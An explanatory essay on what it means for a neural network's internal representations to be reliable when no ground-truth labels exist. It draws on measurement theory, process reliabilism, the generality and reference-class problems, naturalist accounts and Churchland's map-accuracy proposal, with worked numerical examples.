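# Defining the reliability of learned representations without ground truth

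## What reliability, representation and ground truth mean

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as photographs, into outputs, such as category names. In doing so, it produces patterns of internal activity, which researchers call representations. Engineers mostly judge a network by counting how many of its outputs match answers already known to be correct. Representations are harder to judge because there is seldom a list of correct internal patterns to compare them with. Whether they can still count as reliable depends a good deal on what "reliable" means, and the word has at least two different established meanings.

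### From an input to a point in a space

A small network is enough to show the mechanics. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, a philosophy paper from 2011, trained networks to sort photographs of faces into male and female. Each photograph measured 64 by 91 pixels, so it entered the network as a list of 5,824 numbers, one grey level for each pixel. The next layer had 60 units. A unit is a very simple calculator. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve (here the S-shaped sigmoid) that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the activity of unit j is

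h_j = σ(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j5824·x_5824)

where the x's are pixel values, the w's are that unit's weights and σ is the curve. Sixty units give sixty numbers, and that list is the layer's activation vector for the photograph. One last unit did the same kind of sum over the sixty numbers and produced a single output. The researchers read anything above 0.5 as "male" and anything below as "female". Current networks stack many more layers, each with an activation vector of its own.

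Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and sixty fix a point in a space with sixty axes. Nobody can picture that space, but distances in it are as easy to compute as on paper. It is the layer's activation space. Suppose, to keep things drawable, that a layer has only two units and that three faces produce the vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance between the first two is √(0.1² + 0.1²), about 0.14; between the first and the third it is √(0.8² + 0.8²), about 1.13. So the first two faces are close neighbours in this layer and the third lies far off. The full set of such distances, or of who neighbours whom, is the similarity structure. (Straight-line distance is a choice, and other measures can order the same points differently.)

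Before training, the weights are random, so the positions of the points are too. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Because the weights change, the same photograph yields a slightly different vector after each step, and its point moves. In the face network, the output is 0.5 where the last unit's weighted sum is zero, and the points where this happens form a flat sheet through the activation space. Training pushes male faces toward one side of the sheet and female faces toward the other, but it doesn't specify which faces end up as neighbours on a given side.

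The recorded correct answer for each input in that procedure is called a label. In the face experiment, the label was 0 for a female face and 1 for a male one. Practitioners split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that testing a model on the same examples used to choose it usually makes it look better than it is.

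Chance also affects a network's measured accuracy. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing it gives a separately trained network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. With one fixed training recipe, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, but networks from some seeds scored above 95 percent, making over a tenth fewer errors than the average. According to the paper, networks picked for their higher scores would be no more accurate on unseen images from the same source.

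To find out what an activation vector carries, researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to read a given property from the activations. For example, they might train a simple classifier on the sixty-number vectors for faces with and without glasses. If it does well on faces that were not in its training data, the vectors contain information about glasses. Neuroscientists do something similar with brains. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes a study that used scans of a supposedly face-selective brain region to determine, with high accuracy, whether a person was looking at cats, scissors or chairs. A probe also needs labels for the property it is meant to read.

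*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a functional sense of "representation", in which the activation pattern itself is the representation, from a relational sense, in which a representation stands for some target. Networks clearly have activation patterns, but saying that a pattern stands for something is a further claim, and a pattern can get something right or wrong only if it stands for it. Poldrack thinks the claim holds for artificial networks as well as brains, because their internal states are systematically related to the structure of the world, and because a system without such states could not cope with the number of possible inputs.

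### Ground truth

Ground truth is the independently established correct answer, or state of the world, against which someone checks a system. It usually takes the form of labels, but a label is only a record, and the technical definitions reflect this. AKIT's *ground truth*, an entry in an Estonian online glossary, reproduces two definitions from international standards. One refers to annotations "that are taken to be correct", which draw on information from outside the dataset and which later information may refine. The other includes a warning that the term does not imply that labels consistently match real values.

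*Ground Truth*, from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), defines the term for satellite calibration as another measurement of the same phenomenon, not necessarily a more accurate one. If a buoy and a satellite give different sea temperatures, the difference alone does not show which one is wrong.

### Two established senses of reliability

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, the reliability of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. In an example from Guarini and colleagues, a process that produces 100 beliefs, 80 of them true, is 80 percent reliable. The idea is used mainly in process reliabilism. In its simplest form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, this view holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Reliable processes include distinct memory and valid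 deduction, but not guessing or wishful thinking. Usage in machine learning is similar. Grote and colleagues begin by equating a model's reliability with its predictive accuracy, so a classifier that gets 80 of 100 test images right is also 80 percent reliable. Both calculations require knowing which beliefs or predictions are correct.

People who design exams and psychological tests mean something else. For Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, a handbook chapter, reliability concerns how consistent scores are over replications of a measurement procedure. Classical test theory splits each observed score X into a "true score" T and an error E:

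X = T + E

The name "true score" misleads. T is the average score the person would get over endlessly many replications, and Lee and Harris explicitly set aside the reading on which it is the real quantity that the test is after. Errors average out to zero by construction and do not correlate with true scores, so the variance of the scores across a group (the average squared distance from the group's mean) splits the same way, and the reliability coefficient is the share that is not error:

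reliability = variance of T / variance of X = 1 − variance of E / variance of X

It runs from 0 to 1. "Repeatability" is a safer name for this property, because it does not suggest that the scores are correct.

The two senses can give opposite results for the same bathroom scale. If a scale always reads 3 kg too high, five people who weigh 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 kg will get readings of 53, 63, 73, 83 and 93. Every reading is wrong, so the truth ratio is zero. But anyone who steps off and on again gets the same reading, so the readings' variance of 200 comes entirely from real differences between the people, and repeatability is 200/200 = 1, the highest possible value. The constant 3 kg error is included in T, so it does not lower repeatability. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a textbook passage with a version of this example in pounds, calls such a scale "perfectly reliable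 even if it is biased". Lee and Harris state the general rule that bias can damage validity, which is whether a test measures what it should, but does not affect reliability.

Suppose the scale now rusts, so that its readings scatter with an error variance of 2. For the same five people, repeatability falls only to 200/202, or about 0.99. For three people weighing 69, 70 and 71 kg, the same rusty scale has a repeatability of just 0.25, because the variance of their true weights is only two thirds. A coefficient of this kind describes an instrument together with the group it measured, which is easy to forget when the number is reported alone.

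Real scales behave roughly this way. *Accuracy and consistency of weights provided by home bathroom scales* (Yorkin, Spaccarotella and colleagues, 2013) tested 61 scales that people brought from home, 18 with dials and 43 digital, weighing each load twice. For the dial scales, the average reading changed significantly between the two rounds at only one load, 75 kg. Against certified calibration weights, however, the same scales were significantly off at every load, averaging 107.7 kg at 110 kg. Checking consistency required only a second weighing, while checking accuracy required weights whose mass someone else had already established. ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* calls the ability to give a true result "trueness" and the ability to replicate a result "precision".

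Applying repeatability to neural networks requires deciding what counts as a replication, and Lee and Harris stress that no definition is universally correct. Running one photograph twice through the finished face network produces identical activation vectors, but this perfect repeatability shows little. Retraining the network with a new seed generally changes the vector, and retraining it on new photographs can change it more. Agreement across seeds is therefore a more informative test than rerunning the finished network, but like the second weighing, it cannot reveal an error that every training run shares.

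The philosopher Paul Churchland proposes a third sense. He suggests judging a network by the accuracy of its internal map, meaning whether distances in its activation space match similarities among the things represented. He offers this "representational success" as a replacement for truth.

### Defining without ground truth, and estimating without labels

Defining reliability, which means saying what would make a system reliable, is easily confused with estimating how reliable a given system is. Lee and Harris make the same distinction for exams, calling the two conceptualization and estimation, and warn that an estimate can miss what the investigator set out to capture.

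Repeatability, for example, is defined without ground truth. Its definition uses scores and replications but not the real weight of the person on the scale, so a perfect record of everyone's real weight would not change the coefficient.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) estimates a network's error rate without labels. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The procedure is to train two networks on the same data with different random seeds, give both the same fresh unlabelled images, and count how often their answers differ. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, this disagreement rate nearly equals the test error, the share of wrong answers on labelled images. If the networks disagree on 60 of 1,000 unlabelled images, the estimated error rate is about 6 percent.

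The paper proves that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the whole collection of networks that different seeds would produce is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often each answer is correct. Consider images that 90 percent of the runs call "cat" and 10 percent call "dog". If the collection is calibrated, 90 percent of these images are cats and 10 percent are dogs. A network picked at random then errs with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.18. But if every run makes the same mistake, the networks agree, so the estimated error is zero even though the predictions are wrong. Checking calibration also requires labels, because it means comparing predictions with correct answers.

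This method estimates a truth ratio without using labels, but the ratio is still defined in terms of ground truth. Successfully estimating reliability without labels is therefore no evidence that anyone has defined it without ground truth.

### Why the question arises

Much of this matters in practice mainly because labels are often missing or expensive. A person has to inspect each input and write down an answer, and sometimes only an expert can do it. Grote and colleagues raise a further complication with very large general-purpose models. When a model has trained on something like the whole internet, it is unclear whether any test data still counts as unseen.

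Some answers are also disputed, particularly those about what an internal state represents. Poldrack recounts a long argument, which no existing label could have settled, over the brain region in the scissors-and-chairs study. Some held that the region specialises in faces, and others that it serves expert recognition in general, since it also became active when car experts looked at cars and birdwatchers at birds.

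Correct outputs do not show that a representation is reliable either. Grote and colleagues cite a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would score well on test photographs where the wolves were also usually in snow, even though its internal states would be tracking the snow rather than the animal.

Even with unlimited labels, it would be unclear how to score a representation. The statement "this face is male" is true or false, so it can enter a count such as 80 correct out of 100. The vector (0.9, 0.1) is a pair of numbers with no truth value, so we can't count how many of 100 such vectors are correct until someone defines what it means for one of them, or for all of them together, to be right.

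## Philosophical argument: reliability as a share of true beliefs, and naturalist accounts

A process that runs through a series of internal states usually ends in something true or false, such as the output "male" or a person's belief that it is raining. Process reliabilists judge a process by its end result, so they don't have to say what would make an intermediate state correct.

### Goldman's argument

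The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave the view its standard form in 1979, wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using phrases like "good reasons" or "solid evidence". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such phrases leave open what makes reasons good or evidence solid. So he started from examples. He argued that processes that lead to unjustified beliefs, such as hasty generalisation and confused reasoning, produce many false beliefs, while processes that usually lead to justified beliefs, such as perception, produce mostly true ones.

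A process, in this sense, is whatever causes a belief. It takes in sensory stimulation or earlier beliefs and produces a new belief. Whether that belief is justified depends on what actually caused it. Suppose Jones has seen a blue jay in her back yard, which gives her excellent grounds for believing that an animal is there. If she believes it only because a notorious liar told her so, her belief is still unjustified.

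Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, addresses why a high truth ratio should justify a belief by comparing a belief-forming process to a vending machine, which is reliable if it usually delivers what the buyer selected. Similarly, a belief-forming process is reliable if the beliefs it produces are usually true. The process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can still be false. Goldman leaves the cut-off vague because the ordinary word "justified" is vague too.

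Reasoning needs a separate rule, since even perfect reasoning yields falsehoods from false premises. Imagine a scanner that misreads one receipt in ten and a program that adds up the scanned figures without mistakes. Many totals will be wrong, but the fault isn't in the adding. Goldman therefore requires of a process that works on beliefs only that its outputs be mostly true when its inputs are true. (Nobody can apply this test to a single layer of a network, whose inputs are vectors and not beliefs.)

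The view also avoids an old regress. If every belief needs a reason, and that reason needs another, the chain either never ends or goes in a circle. Goldman ends the chain at processes such as perception, whose inputs aren't beliefs. These processes only have to be reliable. The believer doesn't have to know that they are or be able to defend them.

Under Goldman's definition, whether a process is reliable depends on the surroundings as well as on the believer, and many philosophers reject the definition for this reason. Beddor gives the example of a world full of mirages and optical illusions, where sight would be unreliable. Two people could therefore have exactly the same experiences while only one of them has justified beliefs. Similarly, if two copies of a network had identical weights but different users, one could be reliable and the other not. Nobody could tell which from the weights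 alone, because the definition refers to the truth of the outputs, which depends on where the inputs come from.

### Which process is it?

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman named Smith who looks out of her window, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events that produces her belief, from light reaching her eyes to neurons firing, happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can be right 80 or 99 percent of the time. But the chain belongs to many types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. These types produce true beliefs at very different rates, so reliabilism can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone picks one.

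The problem is easy to quantify for a network. Suppose a classifier, like the one that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow and "husky" whenever there isn't. An engineer tests it on 1,000 photographs. Of these, 200 show snow (120 wolves and 80 huskies) and 800 show no snow (20 wolves and 780 huskies), so the network gets 120 + 780 = 900 right. The engineer also trains nine more networks of the same design with other random seeds. They do somewhat worse, and all ten together get 8,200 of 10,000 right. Now suppose the first network correctly outputs "wolf" for one of the photographs of a wolf in snow. How reliable was the process that produced this output?

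| Process type | Correct outputs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| This forward pass (these weights run on exactly these pixels) | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| This model | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| This architecture | 8,200 of 10,000 | 82% |
| This model on photographs with snow | 120 of 200 | 60% |

If justification requires a process that produces at least 80 percent true beliefs, someone who believes the output is justified if the relevant process is the model or the architecture, but unjustified if it is the model on snowy photographs, even though all three descriptions accurately fit the same event.

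Conee and Feldman argue that a solution has to be principled rather than chosen case by case, has to fit plausible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and must not bring back the evaluation that reliability was supposed to explain. "Belief based on adequate evidence" may well be a reliable type, but anyone who uses it has given up on explaining justification by reliability. The type "this model on photographs of wolves in snow" would have a similar problem for the network, since its reliability is 100 percent only because the description includes the correct answer.

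The narrowest type, which covers only cases with exactly the same causes, is at least unique. Conee and Feldman object with the example of a man who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, his "tree number", and gets nine. He concludes that the tree is an elm because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that number of notches, the narrow type is perfectly reliable, and the man's superstition rates as highly as a botanist's training. Rerunning a network on the same pixels gives the same output, so the narrowest type scores either 0 or 100 percent depending on whether that output is right, and reliability adds nothing to correctness.

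Another suggestion, from the philosopher William Alston, is to use psychology to decide. He argues that only one function from experiences to beliefs is really at work when someone forms a belief. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of a pot of boiling water. What happens in the pot is equally a case of water boiling at sea level, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and nothing in physics makes one of these the real one. A network's function, unlike a brain's, is written down in full, but the weights determine only what the network outputs for each input, not which inputs to count.

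In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) gives a more hopeful response, treating one major part of the dispute as empirical: how often people agree when they judge reliability. If they mostly agree about Smith, ordinary talk of reliability may work well enough even though no philosopher has written down the rule. This seems less helpful for networks, since people have no long-standing shared habit of sorting forward passes into kinds.

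Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Buijsman (2023), who requires reliability only in a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones. The range has to be wide enough that a correct output isn't an accident. This seems about right for the wolf photograph if "similar" means something like "also taken in snow", which gives a reliability of 60 percent. But if similarity depends on the animal's build, the range also includes animals on grass, and the figure changes. Someone still has to choose the measure of similarity and then count the correct outputs among the similar cases.

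Conee and Feldman consider the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They may be right about a theory that must give one verdict on every belief, but an engineer can report several of the figures. Anyone deciding whether to trust this particular output would want the 60 percent figure, which the engineer can calculate only after noticing that snow matters and checking the outputs for snowy photographs against their labels.

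### Studying mechanisms in nature

Some philosophers prefer to start from the mechanisms that produce beliefs. In 1969 W. V. Quine proposed that epistemologists stop trying to justify science from some firmer starting point and instead use the methods of psychology to study how people get from sensory stimulation to theories of the world. Researchers who do this rely on existing science to describe both the subject and the subject's surroundings, so they take current science as their ground truth. Quine gave them no score to compute. He also doubted that sentences can be checked against the world one at a time, which makes a tally like "80 of 100 beliefs are true" more questionable than it seemed in Goldman's account.

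Hilary Kornblith combines this naturalism with a reliabilist definition of knowledge. Roth reconstructs his argument in *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, a critical review of Kornblith's book of the same name. The argument starts with scientists who study animal behaviour. They describe ravens that distract a hawk to steal its egg, and piping plovers that lure predators away from their nests. According to Kornblith, the scientists can't say what such behaviours have in common, or predict them, without supposing that the animals represent their surroundings. He adds that we can't explain how whole species act successfully without supposing that natural selection has favoured capacities that tend to produce true beliefs. On this view, knowledge is a real category in nature, much as water is. Kornblith calls it an "ecological kind" because it consists in a fit between an organism and its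 environment.

*Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, a BJPS Review of Books piece on a later book, illustrates the idea with someone who sees a green apple on a table. The visual system starts from two small, flat, upside-down images and still produces a good deal of knowledge about the room. It can do this because it has built-in assumptions about the environment, and those assumptions are true there.

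Roth doubts that saying a raven "knows" something improves anyone's predictions, since saying that ravens near eggs take what they can would work just as well. He also objects that Kornblith brings truth into the science by definition. Kornblith defines knowledge by reliability and reliability by truth, so ethologists never discover the connection between knowledge and truth. Roth's last objection, the most relevant to networks, is that no physical feature marks a system as reliable in the way that atomic structure identifies water. Reliability belongs to a system working in a particular environment, and people find out about it afterwards. Kornblith could probably accept much of this, since the fit between an organism and its environment can't be seen in the organism alone. But it does mean that calling a mechanism natural doesn't remove the need to check its results.

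A history of selection also doesn't by itself guarantee a high truth ratio, because selection can favour a mechanism that is usually wrong. Suppose that a small bird uses 1 unit of energy each time it flees, that failing to flee from a hawk is as bad for it as losing 500 units, and that five hawks come in a season. One alarm mechanism goes off 100 times, including for all five hawks, for a total loss of 100 units. Another goes off four times, always correctly, but misses the fifth hawk, for a total loss of 504. Selection favours the first mechanism, although only 5 percent of its alarms are true.

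### Judging a mechanism by its function

Ruth Millikan, another naturalist, builds this result into her theory. She takes a mechanism's function to be the effect that explains why selection kept its ancestors, so a thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Almost all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, yet fertilising eggs is their function. She treats signs in the same way. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger, however many false alarms there were. Millikan calls the circumstances that explain past successes Normal conditions, capitalised because they needn't be usual. A mechanism can fail because it is defective or because Normal conditions are missing, and a truth ratio alone doesn't distinguish the two.

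For this account to apply to the wolf classifier, training would have to give its activations a function, as selection gave one to the beaver's tail slap. Millikan allows learning as well as evolution to create functions, and gradient descent retains changes to the weights because of their effects, even though it doesn't breed networks and discard the less successful ones. The activations would also need something to use them, just as other beavers use the tail slap. The later layers and the output unit can plausibly do this.

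The harder requirement is that an explanation of why training kept these weights must mention wolves, but the training procedure only compares outputs with labels. If the labels are accurate, the explanation arguably does include the animals, by way of the labels. If the labeller had marked every animal with a collar as a husky, training would have kept the weights because they tracked collars.

Suppose now that all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did. Millikan's account then gives a good reason to regard the later mistakes about huskies in snow as failures outside Normal conditions. It is less clear what the internal state stands for, since wolves and snow were both present on every successful occasion. Philosophers have long debated the same question about frogs, which catch flies by snapping at any small dark moving thing. Millikan looks at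 what the user of the sign needs, which for the frog is food. That approach would favour wolves over snow here.

In this theory, truth matters as a fact about the past. A mechanism's signs matched the world on the occasions that explain why the mechanism exists. A network that had the same weights as a trained one by luck would have no function. So one can't determine a network's function just by inspecting it after training. One would need to know what was in the training photographs as well as what the labels said.

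### Barns, facades and the reference class

Goldman imagined a man, Henry, who drives through the countryside, points at a real barn and says "That's a barn", without knowing that all the other "barns" in the area are painted facades. Henry is right, but seemingly only by luck. *Inferentialism and knowledge* (Zalabardo, 2017) discusses Robert Brandom's version of the story. In it, Henry's county has one real barn and 999 facades, while the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns. The rest of the country is full of facades, but real barns are the majority in the world as a whole.

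If every county has 1,000 barn-like buildings and Henry calls them all barns, he is right 0.1 percent of the time in his own county and about 99 percent of the time across the state (99,001 times in 100,000). If fifty more states of the same size each have one real barn per county, the figure for the country drops to about 2 percent. These figures differ only in the reference class, the set of cases over which one counts, while Henry and the barn in front of him stay the same. Brandom concludes that "nothing in the way the world is privileges one of those reference classes".

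Even if we agree that the process is "identifying barns by sight from a car", we still have to decide whether to measure its share of true beliefs over the county or the country. Conee and Feldman treat the choice of situations as a separate task for reliabilists, and for their own purposes they borrow Alston's answer, which is to use the situations that people typically encounter. Brandom's point is that "typically" has no fixed boundary.

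Zalabardo's reply is to do without a boundary. The facades worry us, he argues, because Henry might have been looking at one of them, and this was far more likely for a facade down the road than for one a thousand miles away. So every facade should count, weighted by the probability that he would be in front of it. Zalabardo works this out for a different theory from Goldman's, in which knowledge depends on how well a belief tracks the truth. One ingredient is sensitivity, the probability that Henry doesn't believe there is a barn when there isn't one:

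Pr(no belief | no barn) = Pr(no belief | facade) × Pr(facade | no barn) + Pr(no belief | empty spot) × Pr(empty spot | no barn)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Henry recognizes that there is no barn 5 percent of the time when he looks at a facade and 99 percent of the time when he looks at an empty field. If facades are common where he is likely to be, so that Pr(facade | no barn) is 0.7, then sensitivity is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.33. If facades are rare there and the probability is 0.02, sensitivity is about 0.97. Distant counties hardly affect either result, because he is unlikely to be in them.

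Zalabardo finally requires a high ratio between the probability that Henry believes there is a barn when there is one and the probability that he believes it when there isn't. If Henry recognises real barns 99 percent of the time, the ratio is about 1.5 among the facades and about 34 elsewhere. Using a ratio also accounts for the fact that Henry might never have taken this drive, which lowers both probabilities but shouldn't count against what he knows.

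The reply works well for Henry, at least if probabilities of location are as objective as Zalabardo takes them to be. He derives them from the laws of nature and, for simplicity, lets them depend on distance alone. For a network, the corresponding weights would be the probabilities that it receives each kind of input. Those depend, for example, on whether a wildlife agency in Alaska buys the software, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive a usable number for that from the laws of nature.

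Kornblith and Millikan can also answer Brandom by appealing to the environment in which a capacity developed. For an evolved capacity, that environment is somewhat vaguely defined. For a trained network it is better defined, because the training photographs form a finite set that someone may have kept. But the people who deploy a network usually want to know how well it will do on inputs outside that set, and they can't tell from its history which of those inputs to count.

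Machine-learning researchers mostly stipulate the reference class. Grote and colleagues define the accuracy of a classifier f as the probability that f(X) = Y, where X is an input, Y is its label, and the pair is drawn at random from a probability distribution P. Here P is the reference class, and in practice engineers choose it when they decide where to collect their data.

### Accounts made for machine learning

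Once P is fixed, statisticians can say how far a test score is likely to mislead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of this kind, gives the following for a test set of 1,000 photographs that played no part in choosing the model:

Pr(test score is off by 5 points or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2 × 1000 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.013

So the wolf classifier's 90 percent is very probably close to its real accuracy on P. But only 20 percent of the test photographs showed snow. If that share rises to 80 percent in winter, with the same mix of animals in each setting, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 97.5, or 67.5 percent. The inequality still holds for P, but the photographs the classifier now receives no longer come from P.

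Grote and colleagues discuss several ways a model can prove unreliable. Background conditions can shift, as when the COVID-19 virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A model can change the conditions it predicts, for instance when governments use epidemiological forecasts to decide on lockdowns. Models also learn shortcuts, such as diagnosing disease from annotations in the margins of medical images, and attackers can alter an input imperceptibly so that the model gets it badly wrong. No general guarantee covers all of these cases, and engineers work largely by trial and error, which includes testing on labelled data from elsewhere.

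In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán asks when a scientist who uses a model is justified in believing its output. Adapting Goldman's view, he thinks the scientist should point to "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm's inner workings rather than try to explain those workings. Some indicators are technical, such as how the developers collected the data and tested the code. Others concern scientific practice, such as whether the model implements accepted theory, and others are social, such as whether the relevant communities accept the model after open debate. No single indicator is decisive, and their weight varies with the context.

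Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 730 of which showed people who were wanted or had convictions, and reported a score of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95 percent correct, though strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random photograph from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, performance fell to 48 percent, about what guessing would give, which suggests that the original result wasn't just memorisation.

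Durán nevertheless denies that the output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, although the planets don't move as it describes, and that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully.

The example is a good argument against equating reliability with a test score, but it less clearly supports leaving truth aside, as Durán largely does. He says he won't discuss the indicators as conducive to truth, and he describes a reliable model as one that tends to produce outputs with "scientific value". Yet he explains scientific value partly as correspondence with accepted scientific results. He adds that if failures persist over time, their frequency will mark a model as unreliable, but somebody has to recognise those failures. The natural complaint about the face network is also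 about ground truth, because its labels recorded convictions and warrants in one collection of photographs, which is far from recording a link between faces and crime.

Grote and colleagues have a different worry, that computational reliabilism may presuppose the understanding it was meant to supply. Some of its safeguards rely on expert judgment and on a field's existing standards for using models. But machine learning is unsettling those standards in medicine and criminal justice, and people disagree about how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's risk estimate.

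They also point out that a model is seldom used alone. A doctor weighs its output against other evidence, so the process that matters to a patient may be the doctor and the model together, which is another candidate for the relevant process type. Genin and Grote (2021), whose work they discuss, argue that we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether doctors make more reliable decisions with it. Ideally, researchers would run randomised clinical trials, though these are harder to design for software than for drugs. Such a trial would assess the doctors' decisions rather than just the model's output, and researchers would still need to establish independently which decisions were right.

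## Philosophical argument: Churchland's replacement of truth by accurate mapping

Paul Churchland keeps Goldman's idea that knowledge must come from a reliable process, but he applies it to the internal states themselves, not just to the beliefs that result. He argues for this in *What Happens to Reliabilism When It Is Liberated from the Propositional Attitudes?*, chapter 6 of his *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007). Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or suspecting that something is so. Their content can be stated in a sentence, such as "it is raining", which can be true or false.

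### Knowledge without sentences

Churchland argues first that most knowledge doesn't take this form. An octopus finds its way among rocks and kelp, but he thinks it is romantic nonsense to credit it with a series of beliefs. He sees people as not so different, and describes driving twenty miles while thinking hard about Hume's argument against miracles, then remembering nothing of the road. He also points to global aphasia, in which a stroke destroys the brain areas that handle language. These patients can't produce or understand sentences, yet according to Churchland they can still play chess, cook dinner and drive across the state.

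These examples are open to dispute, since a patient who stops at a red light arguably believes that it is red, even if she cannot put it into words. The argument is stronger for artificial networks. Their weights and activation vectors have no truth value, so if they can be good or bad representations, they must be judged by some standard other than truth.

Churchland rejects the idea that a representation amounts to knowledge if it leads to successful behaviour, which resembles the view of some pragmatist philosophers that a true belief is one that works. He says that "success" is vague, and that representations guide behaviour only in combination, so it is hard to credit any one of them. His main reason is that knowledge is supposed to explain success. Saying that a rat gets out of a maze quickly because it knows the layout explains nothing if knowing the layout just means getting out quickly.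 He therefore needs to define his standard without mentioning behaviour.

### Accuracy without truth

He finds one in road maps. A road map of Los Angeles is accurate to the degree that it preserves the relative distances between the city's roads and junctions. In a perfect map, every distance on paper is the same fraction of the real one:

distance on the map between a and b = k × real distance between a and b, with the same k for every pair

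If three towns lie 10, 20 and 25 km apart, a map that puts them 2, 4 and 5 cm apart is perfectly accurate, with k equal to 0.2 cm per kilometre. A map that instead puts the last pair 3 cm apart is wrong about that pair but right about the others, so accuracy comes in degrees.

A map can meet the definition however it came about. Churchland imagines spilling a spoonful of spaghetti in sauce onto a blank sheet, where the noodles happen to land in exactly the pattern of the Los Angeles freeways. The stain is then an accurate map of the freeways. He adds that people would be unlikely to trust it without first checking it against a more authoritative map.

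Churchland calls this kind of accuracy representational success, and he extends it from paper maps to activation spaces. In one of his main examples, Garrison Cottrell and Janet Metcalfe trained a network with 80 units in its middle layer on roughly 100 images of faces and other things. After training, the images without faces sat close together near the origin, male and female faces occupied separate regions, and photographs of the same person clustered around a "prototype" point. These prototypes correspond to the towns on the road map. The activation space is an accurate map of faces to the degree that the distances among its prototypes match the real similarities among faces.

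This map contains a good deal of general information. When the network received a photograph of a woman called Mary with a fifth of her face covered by a blindfold, it still identified her, and the middle layer's activations contained a fair reconstruction of her eyes. (Presumably it would have supplied the same eyes if Mary had had a black eye that day.)

Only the whole arrangement can be accurate in this sense. A single dot on a blank sheet doesn't map anything, and Churchland thinks the same is true of a single activation vector deep inside a network. Patterns at the retina are an exception, because they correspond to the scene point by point, as a photograph does.

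### When a map counts as knowledge

The spaghetti map is accurate only by luck, and Churchland agrees with Goldman that accuracy reached by luck isn't knowledge. So he sets two conditions for a whole map, which he calls a conceptual framework, and two parallel conditions for a single activation vector.

| | It must be accurate | Its origin must be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | Distances among its prototypes match similarities in the domain | The process that produced it reliably builds roughly accurate maps |
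| Single vector | The situation that caused it is of the kind that the framework assigns to that point | The mechanism that produced it generally produces accurate vectors |

With these conditions he can distinguish single errors from chronic ones. A single error is a wrong location on a good map. For example, a car's satellite navigation may briefly show the car on a bridge when it is in another part of town, although the stored street map is good. A chronic error comes from the map itself. Churchland's example is people who take the Earth to be immobile and so see the setting sun as moving downward. A network that arranged its points by the amount of snow in a photograph would make chronic errors about huskies, and a better camera would not correct them.

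Churchland concludes that people and other animals regularly have knowledge, though he also expects chronic errors. But he offers little support for the reliability condition on frameworks. He admits that we understand the processes that shape the brain's connections so poorly that we can do little more than appeal to their integrity.

For single vectors, Churchland points out that losing a few neurons does little harm because each representation is spread over so many, and that a trained network can compensate for noise by drawing on what it has learned. But this resistance to damage and noise is mostly a kind of repeatability. It helps the same face produce nearly the same vector each time, even if the framework puts that face in the wrong place.

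### What remains of truth

To test how far this account does without truth, we can return to the three faces with vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). We call them A, B and C and, for simplicity, treat each as a prototype. The distances from A to B, B to C and A to C are in the ratio 1 : 7 : 8. Suppose someone measures the three people's jaws and asks their ages (the numbers are invented).

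| Pair | Distance in activation space | Difference in jaw width | Difference in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.14 | 2 mm | 40 years |
| B and C | 0.99 | 14 mm | 35 years |
| A and C | 1.13 | 16 mm | 5 years |

This activation space maps jaw widths perfectly but maps ages about as badly as it could, because it puts the two people closest in age furthest apart. The vectors are the same in both cases, so we can't tell how accurate they are until we know what they are supposed to map and have measurements of it.

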